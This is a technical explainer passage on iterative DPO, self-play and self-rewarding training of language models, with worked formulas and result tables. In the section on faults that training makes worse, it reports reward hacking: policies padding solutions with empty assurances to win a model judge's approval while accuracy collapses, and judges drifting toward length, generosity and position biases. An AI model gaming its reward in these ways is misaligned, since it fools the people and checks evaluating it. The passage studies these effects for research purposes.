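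The saving looks real, but the size of the improvement over the starting model should be interpreted more carefully. Iterative DPO raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10 points, less than random rewards did in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so the result needs a control run with randomly labelled pairs. Training also seems to have mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In the single-round experiment with right and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. Tu and colleagues themselves say that DPO lacks the exploration needed for long, large-scale training.

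### Other people's text as the winner

Supervised fine-tuning datasets contain good answers but no bad ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, got the bad ones from the model. In their method, SPIN, the dataset's answer y is always the winner and the current model's answer y′ is always the loser. With the logistic loss that they chose, the objective is DPO's, with the previous round's policy π_t as the reference:

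$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The method labels the dataset's answer as better without comparing it with the model's. This assumes that the dataset is better than the model, and the method stops improving the model when that is no longer true. If the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the dataset's, either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the one labelled better. If the policy then opens a gap of 1 between their implicit rewards, the loss is 0.31 when the answer with the higher reward is labelled better and 1.31 when the other is, averaging 0.81. With no gap the loss is 0.69, so it is lowest when the policy stays the same.

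Before that point, a perfectly trained round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p_data is the dataset's distribution. Take a prompt with two possible answers, the second of which appears 80% of the time in the dataset and 20% of the time in the model's output. At beta 2, the model's figure rises to 50% after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three. At beta 1, it reaches 80% at once. At smaller values the formula overshoots. Chen, Deng and colleagues used 0.1 until the last round, where the exact solution would put nearly all the probability on the second answer, so their short training runs presumably stopped well before reaching it. They raised beta to 5 for the last round.

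The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the same prompts. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat instead lowered the average to 57.2. DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 gave 61.3, which SPIN passed in its second round. Most of SPIN's improvement came on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by about a point.

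The paper describes the winning answers as human, but they came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn more from a stronger model's text by contrasting that text with its own answers. The Olmo 3 developers did something similar when they paired a strong model's answers with a weak one's. The experiment doesn't show a model improving without outside help, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how much the method can achieve.

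### The model's own implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues wanted to keep improving a DPO-trained model without an answer key or a stock of better answers. In their method, DICE, the current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. DICE scores each answer with the implicit reward from the last DPO round, which is the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the current and previous policies. It then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trains on these pairs with DPO. The next round uses the log-ratio between the two newest policies.

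It isn't obvious why training on these pairs should help, because they add no preference data from outside the model. If training were perfect, the implicit reward would match the original reward, so further rounds would have the same effect as a smaller beta. Two rounds, for example, would be equivalent to one round at half the beta.

In practice, training on a fixed set of pairs is far from perfect, so new answers can help. Through DPO, the model learns something about what makes an answer better, and the log-ratio applies this to the answers the model writes now. The log-ratio differs from confidence, because an improbable answer scores highly if the last round of training made it much more probable than before. The information still comes from whoever labelled the first dataset, and DICE applies it to new answers along with that dataset's mistakes.

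One such mistake was a bias towards long answers. With the plain implicit reward, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for length:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |y| is the number of characters. A search picks the α that makes winners and losers equally long on average, which for Zephyr was 0.023. They also fill half of each round's data with pairs from the original dataset, to stop the model from drifting on its own errors. After one round of training on this mixture, Zephyr's results depended heavily on α:

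| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | 19.0% | 1,848 |
| 0.046 | 14.9% | 1,185 |

With the right length penalty but no old pairs, the win rate was 18.9%, so nearly all of the first-round improvement came from the length penalty.

After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama 3. When the same models instead scored the answers by following a judging prompt, their win rates reached 14.1% and 21.8%. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose beta by its results on AlpacaEval 2, which makes these figures slightly optimistic. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 had rated the pairs in the original dataset and a GPT-4 model judged the results. But the gains held on ArenaHard with a Mistral model as judge, where Llama 3 rose from 22.3 to 39.1.

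The DICE paper also compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the reward model 62.4%. This is weaker evidence for the implicit reward than it looks, because the pairs came from the DICE dataset and so had the largest differences in length-corrected implicit reward. A fair test would use pairs chosen at random.

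### Aiming for a win rate

All these methods assume that each answer has a fixed reward, which fails when preferences are circular, such as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) replaces the reward with a win rate, the chance that an answer beats one drawn from the current policy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer is preferred. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

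In the earlier circular example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their win rates are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.55. C does best because it usually beats A, the policy's most common answer. As C becomes more common, B's win rate rises. The equilibrium is where all three answers are equally likely, because every win rate is then one half.

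Each round of SPPO multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × win rate) and rescales. The constant η does the job of 1/β. In practice, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model compares them to estimate the win rates ŵ, and training minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat w(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability, one that wins more often should become more probable, and one that wins less often should become less probable. Unlike DPO, this rule sets a separate target for each answer. For a single pair with a clear winner, the targets for the two implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. For the worked pair at β = 0.1, the loss (multiplied by β² to match the scale of the implicit rewards) is 0.50 at the start, 0.25 when the better answer gains probability and the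 worse one loses it, and 0.89 when both lose probability. DPO, IPO and KTO all failed to favour the outcome where the better answer gains and the worse one loses over the outcome where both lose.

SPPO used 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters to bring a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 38.8%. Wu and colleagues report that it also beat iterative DPO and IPO on other tests, where those methods tended to get worse as they optimised the preference model's score. In SPPO's self-play, the model's opponent is itself, but a separate model compares the answers. The convergence proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds, so it guarantees little about the last policy after a few rounds.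 *S-SPPO* (2026) proposes refining SPPO by adjusting the preference margin according to how similar in meaning the two answers are.

### How many rounds help

The 2024 experiments gained most in the first round and less in each one after it:

| Method and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
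| SPIN, average of six tests | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| DICE, Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | not reported | not reported |

Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. The model in Tu and colleagues' experiment had nearly stopped improving after three rounds, and they raised the sampling temperature to get a little more improvement from the last three.

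*ImProver 2* (2026) reports similar results from applying the method of Pang and colleagues to rewriting formal proofs, for example to make them shorter. Most of the gain came in the first two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off or got worse. Different measures peaked in different rounds, so its developers kept a separate version of the model for each measure. They think the model had already learned the common, high-value rewrites, and that later rounds trained on narrower and noisier examples.

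Prompt difficulty also matters. In *A Task-Centric Theory*, gains on GSM8K often slowed after the second round. Test accuracy fell from round to round when the training questions were too easy, and became unstable when they were too hard. In *Better, Faster* (2026), accuracy with STaR and ReST-EM, which don't use pairs, also rose and then declined over five rounds on medical exam questions. A method that collected more of the difficult examples kept improving through all five, though by less each time. If a developer wants to run more than two or three rounds, new and harder prompts will probably help more than reusing the old ones.

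Extra rounds can also strengthen traits that nobody scored. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes planting a trait in a model with a small set of examples, then running repeated cycles of DPO. When each cycle started from the previous model, two of the traits tested generally grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. The text stayed more coherent than under repeated supervised fine-tuning, but the sentences became drastically shorter.

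## The model as judge of its own answers

In each round, iterative DPO trains a policy on new pairs of its own answers, and each pair needs a label showing which answer is better. An answer key can supply the label for mathematics, but there is no key for a request to soften an angry email. A language model can judge the answers instead, because it can be prompted to score answers as well as write them.

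When the policy judges its own answers, only the scoring instructions come from outside the model. Training can help only if the model recognises a good answer more reliably than it writes one, and if its judging errors are not all in the same direction.

### A separate model as judge

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaced some human labels with a model's judgements. A model criticises and revises answers using a written list of principles, and its feedback provides the data for training a reward model. Reinforcement learning with that reward model then proceeds as it does with human feedback. This method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

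*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison by Harrison Lee and others, who found that AI feedback and human feedback worked about equally well. Lee's team also had the judge score answers directly during training, which removed the need for a reward model, but running the judge inside PPO took a lot of computation.

In these methods, the source of the reward stays frozen while the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues saw this as a limit, since a frozen judge can't improve along with the policy it scores, and proposed using a single model as both policy and judge. Judging answers is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge and produce better training data for itself in the next round.

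### The self-rewarding loop

The experiment started from the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B, called M0, and two small seed sets. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers.

The first set had 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers, to teach the model to follow instructions. The second had 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. The human rankings came without scores or reasons, so a model fine-tuned on the first set wrote them, and the team kept only the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking order. Fine-tuning M0 on both sets produced M1.

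The judging prompt asks for a score out of five, with one point for each of these:

1. The answer is relevant to the question.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements in a useful way.
4. It is clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it.
5. It shows expert knowledge, fits the user's question closely and contains nothing superfluous.

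The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. The team also tried a five-point prompt that described the scores as separate quality levels instead of points to add up. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt and only 26.6% with the quality-level prompt.

The model then went through rounds of iterative DPO, with beta set to 0.1 and the model itself as the reward function. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed prompts, and the current model wrote four answers to each. The current model then scored every answer three times, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt formed a preference pair.

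Suppose the scores for one prompt were:

| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

C becomes the winner and D the loser. If the judge had scored each answer only once, B would have been the loser instead.

Training on 3,964 preference pairs from M1's answers produced M2, and training on 6,942 pairs from M2's answers produced M3. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and no correction for length.

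| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.2%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). In direct comparisons, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. The model didn't improve when the team added only the high-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data instead of training on preference pairs.

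### Did the answers get better or only longer?

Self-Rewarding Language Models is best known for its claim that a model's answering and judging improve together, but its evidence on judging is weak. Most of the judge's improvement came from the human rankings in the seed data, which raised its agreement with human preferences from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added only 3 points. The test had about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points. The judge also put all the answers to a prompt in the human order only 14.3% of the time, probably because of tied scores, whereas a random ordering of three answers would succeed 17% of the time.

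The answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to score long answers higher. If GPT-4 and the model in training both do this, a longer answer raises the reward and the final test score without being any better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their results preliminary.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the procedure with smaller models and reported win rates both with and without a correction for length. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model they found:

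| Stage | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose by 12 points, much as in the original experiment, but the corrected win rate ended almost where it began. A weaker Mistral model that the team had fine-tuned themselves started and ended at 10.7%.

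Self-judging can still work. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a self-rewarding run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a rule against choosing long answers as winners. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, and the answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. The starting model was stronger, and the rule kept the judge's preference for length out of the training pairs.

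Both outcomes would make sense if the effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are random or consistent. Random errors weaken the training signal but largely cancel out across thousands of pairs. A preference for length affects every pair in the same way, and its effect builds up because each round starts from the longer answers that the last one produced. A fairly accurate judge with a consistent bias can therefore make a policy worse, even though a mediocre judge whose errors are mostly random can still improve it.

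Three of the paper's authors also compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the baseline, the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 instruction examples alone. The comparison was blind, and later models won by larger margins. The improvement therefore did not appear only in GPT-4's ratings. But the sample was small, the raters had designed the method, and people too can favour longer answers.

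Self-rewarding training also relied on outside help. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had learned from over a million human annotations. Within each round, Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model to decide when to stop training. The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised fine-tuning on the seed data, so the evidence for self-rewarding comes from the other two.

Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell slightly over the two rounds, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge dropped from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the seed prompts, few of which needed reasoning, and conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Answers to reasoning problems are also harder for a model to judge than the tone of an email, because a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to see what is wrong with a solution.

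### Training the judge as well

After the seed stage, self-rewarding trains the model only on answers, so its judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer.

In each round the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer eleven times. To train the judge, a program picks the answer with the most varied scores for each prompt. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry-type formula converts the results into ratings. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements form a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements together.

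The rule against long winners works on the pairs of answers. With S_max and S_min for the highest and lowest average scores, and ρ for a setting between 0 and 1, the winner is the shortest answer with a score of at least

$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the loser is the longest answer with a score of at most

$$S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

Take five answers with these invented scores and lengths:

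| Answer | Average score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,900 |
| B | 4.4 | 1,700 |
| C | 4.1 | 2,000 |
| D | 3.8 | 2,400 |
| E | 3.6 | 900 |

Choosing by score alone pairs A with E, and the winner is three times as long as the loser. With ρ at 0.3, answers scoring 4.3 or more count as equally good, and answers scoring 3.9 or less count as equally bad. The pair is then B and D, and the winner is the shorter answer. If the scores are accurate, B and D differ less in quality than A and E.

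After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate reached 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length rule. On ArenaHard, the scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. The team tested it on 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. By the fourth round the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for plain self-rewarding and 56.0% for the original model. Random guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is nearly 4 points. When each model instead picked the best and worst of seven answers itself, GPT-4 agreed with both about 64.5% of the time. Training uses pairs of this second kind, which helps explain how such a weak judge can produce useful data.

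The other option is to keep outside preferences in the training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained one model with GRPO on three kinds of task at once:

| Task | What the model writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding problems | A solution | A program that checks it |
| Sets of answers already ranked by people or other models | A score for each answer | How well the scores reproduce the known ranking |
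| Open-ended requests | Eight answers | The model's own scores for the eight |

The reward for the second task is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a model that gets one pair wrong earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended requests, so that the model learns to judge before it has to rely on its own scores.

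Training Qwen2.5-7B this way gave an AlpacaEval score of 44.8, compared with 42.2 when a separately trained judge supplied the rewards. The average over the maths tests was 35.7, compared with 32.7. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the AlpacaEval advantage was similar, but the maths averages were level.

Lu and colleagues also measured how well their models judged, using RewardBench, a public test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The untrained model scored 57.2. Training on checked problems and self-scored requests, without ranked answers, raised the score only to 62.4. Training on ranked answers and checked problems raised it to 85.2, above the separate judge's 83.6. Checked reasoning problems therefore seem to help a model judge, but only when combined with externally ranked answers. The highest-scoring model had never scored its own answers in training, so it remains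 unclear whether self-scoring improves judgement.

### When the model's two rewards disagree

A model trained with DPO can also rank two answers by their implicit rewards. Zhou and colleagues compared this ranking with the one from the judging prompt on the same pairs. In every round of self-rewarding, the two rankings differed on between 48% and 53% of pairs.

If the judge is right with probability a, the implicit reward is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

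$$a(1-b) + (1-a)\,b$$

When a is one half, this is one half whatever the value of b. That is probably what happened, since on RewardBench the judge built from the weaker Mistral model was right only about half the time, and the one built from the chat model about 60%. The disagreement was nearly as high on pairs from the previous round, where the implicit reward had just learned the earlier judge's choices, so the new judge was in effect disagreeing with the old one.

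The proposed fix applies DPO only to pairs where both rewards rank the same answer higher. It also adds a loss term that brings the two rewards' predictions closer whenever at least one is 70% confident or more. If each reward were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs and be right on 84% of those. But errors within one model are unlikely to be independent, and the extra term makes them less independent because it favours agreement whether or not the shared ranking is correct.

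For the weaker Mistral model, the length-controlled win rates were:

| What labelled the pairs | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Judge and implicit reward, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The second row fits the result of Chen, Liu and colleagues, whose models also improved more from their implicit reward than from a judging prompt. The last row reflects more than agreement between the two rewards, because that version also averaged four judging prompts, corrected for length and adjusted the reference model. Leaving out any one component in the final round lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On RewardBench, the two rewards were most accurate on the pairs where they agreed. Scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic) hardly changed under any of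 the methods.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

A single score for a long solution gives the model little to learn from, and models assign such scores badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to judge mathematical reasoning. Its scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgement only 32% of the time, while its choices between two possible next steps agreed 88% of the time. Part of the gap exists because a choice between two options is easier to match than a score on a scale.

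Their method therefore compares steps. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step, compares every candidate with every other, and counts the wins. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the candidate with the fewest. If all six have the same number of wins, the model goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, treating the question and the earlier steps as the prompt, so a good step is no longer penalised for a mistake later in the solution.

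The team started from Qwen2.5-Math models and ran three rounds after the seed stage. These are averages over six maths tests:

| Model and method | After seed training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, scores for whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, comparison of steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion parameters, scores for whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
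| 72 billion parameters, comparison of steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Judging steps looks better at both model sizes, but the gains depend on few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the AMC test 40, yet each test counts for a sixth of the average. The larger model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, and those eight answers account for about four fifths of its improvement. Training with random rewards has raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, so this experiment also needs a random-reward control.

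The smaller model's accuracy as a judge barely changed during the three rounds. Seed training raised its score on a test of step judgements from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after the rounds the score was 92.2%. OpenAI's o1 had written the seed judgements, and the team kept those that agreed with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a public dataset of labelled reasoning steps. The model was therefore judging its own answers with a skill it had learned from o1.

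### Rewards for tasks without a known answer

A general instruction to rate an answer out of five leaves most of the decision to the judge. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer to a prompt should contain. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is a prominent example. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give three points for naming the warning signs of a heart attack, two for saying when to call an ambulance, and one for plain language. An answer that meets the first and third items gets four of the six points, a reward of 0.67. The judge still decides whether the answer meets each item, but these decisions are narrower, and the rubric's writer supplies information about the task.

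Moonshot AI had Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, use rubrics to compare its own answers with one another. The developers kept updating the model's judging on tasks with checkable answers so that its more subjective verdicts would stay accurate.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reduced the judge's task to answering plain questions. Their method, RLME, shows the judge a problem and a solution, asks "Is the answer correct?", and uses the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". With several questions k and several judges j, the reward is a weighted sum of logarithms:

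$$r(x,y) = \sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

Here p is the probability of the desired reply, and the developer sets the weights v and w. Training uses a variant of GRPO that, like Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With one judge and one question, a group of four answers might give:

| Probability of "Yes" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.61 |
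| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.47 |

The judge doesn't have to generate any text, so each verdict takes little compute. The logarithm means that training gives the largest penalties to answers the judge firmly rejects.

With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as both policy and judge, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%. Averaged over six trials, it stayed close throughout to the accuracy of a run with the answer key. This is a striking result for a method without labels, but without a random-reward control it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the judge's verdicts and how much from better formatting. Results were similar whether the judge was the current policy or a frozen copy from before training, so here training did not make the policy a noticeably better judge.

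Asking a model plain questions about its own answers can reward qualities that an answer key can't measure. In one experiment, the prompt included the correct answer during training and a random wrong answer during testing. Models rewarded for matching the answer key, or for solutions judged correct, learned to argue for whatever answer the prompt contained. A model rewarded for solutions judged to lead logically from the question to an answer was right more than 80% of the time despite the wrong hint.

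In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts took an ordinary answer-key reward and added a question about whether the supplied text supported the answer. Accuracy on the reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, but it rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, which tests whether the model follows a text that contradicts common knowledge.

Self-judging has also reached long research tasks, on which a single attempt produces code, data and a written report. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, describe a method called MASS, in which copies of one model work as a team:

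1. The model writes a workflow, a plan that gives each copy a role and says what it should report back.
2. The copies carry out the plan.
3. The model compares the result with the best one so far, keeps the better workflow, and uses its own feedback to write the next.
4. The team runs the best workflow 18 times, and the model compares the results in pairs.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on records of up to 15 of the highest-ranked runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt.

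The last step is meant to make the model organise its work well without instructions. The researchers ran two cycles of the method on Qwen3.6-27B, using eight training tasks from finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three new tasks, and preferred the trained model's in 53.9% of comparisons after the first cycle and 69.9% after the second. The score on ScienceAgentBench, a public test of scientific programming, rose from about 29% to 32%, but the score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

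The model's agreement with the two outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then to 93%, although the training data contained no examples of judging. This rise is much larger than in the earlier experiments and is the best support so far for the idea that learning to do a task also teaches a model to judge it. But there were only three test tasks, and a bias that the outside judges share with the model would raise both the agreement and the win rate. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sped up the search for good workflows less when it only judged them than when it also wrote them, so the model's main weakness at this stage may have been in proposing improvements.

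### Faults that training makes worse

Judges also overvalue features other than length, and an external reward model can overvalue length too. When the Meta-Rewarding team used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the pairs of answers, the length-controlled win rate after the first round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. The team suspected that the reward model favoured longer answers.

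Their meta-judge developed two biases. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Training on those preferences made the judge score more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement was presented first. When two judgements gave the same score, it preferred the first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second. The team trained the model's judging only in those two rounds and trained only its answering in the last two.

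Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above those of other writers, and that models better at recognising their own text showed this preference more strongly. The preference distorts comparisons between different models. In self-rewarding, both answers come from the same model, so a uniform preference for its own text raises both scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The preference does harm if it is stronger for answers more typical of the model, because training then reinforces what the model was already likely to write.

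The most damaging fault is that a model judge can reward confident wording instead of correctness. When Rentschler and Roberts continued their GSM8K run long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repetitions of the final answer. The judge output "Yes" for them even when the answer was wrong.

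Accuracy also collapsed when a panel of four models acted as judges. The panel made the reward smoother, but averaging several judges removes only the errors they don't share, and the policy found phrases that most of the panel accepted.

A small number of known answers helped far more. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for some of the training problems and left the rest of the method unchanged. Accuracy stayed stable with known answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%. In a training set the size of GSM8K's, 1% is about 75 problems, few enough for one person to solve by hand. A task such as softening an angry email has no single correct answer to show the judge.

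## Agreement and confidence as rewards

Majority votes and confidence scores can serve as rewards without the written criteria that a model is given when it judges its own answers. Researchers call these rewards intrinsic because a program can compute them from the model's own samples and probabilities. Training on them can make a model more accurate only if it tends to be right when its samples agree or when it is confident.

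### Voting on the answer

A common way to get better maths answers from a model without training it is to draw many solutions and keep the most common final answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this vote into a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
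2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer that nobody has checked.
3. Half of the solutions go into training, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model, and the next vote uses solutions from the updated model.

With a(y) for the final answer of solution y, and N solutions in the vote, the reward is

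$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\Big[a(y) = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(y_i) = a']\Big]$$

The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not more than half. Accuracy before and after training was:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |
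| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |

Each model trained on the questions it then answered, so these aren't ordinary test scores. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on tests whose questions it hadn't trained on.

Zuo and colleagues found that training on votes raised a model's accuracy above that of the vote itself. On AMC, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were over 20 points more accurate than a vote over 16 answers from the untrained model. On MATH-500, training on votes improved a 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as training on the correct answers to the same questions.

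Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer within the token limit. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty was probably not what held it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

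The vote also can't account for all 36.7 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500, because random rewards raised the same model's score by 21 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The Llama result is better evidence that the vote helps, since random rewards did little for Llama models.

### Can a wrong vote give the right reward?

On AIME, the pseudo-label chosen by vote was correct for only 37% of the questions when training began, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call "lucky hits". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The untrained model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the pseudo-label.

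The 92% is high partly because the model was right on only about 13% of its attempts. A program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from those rewards.

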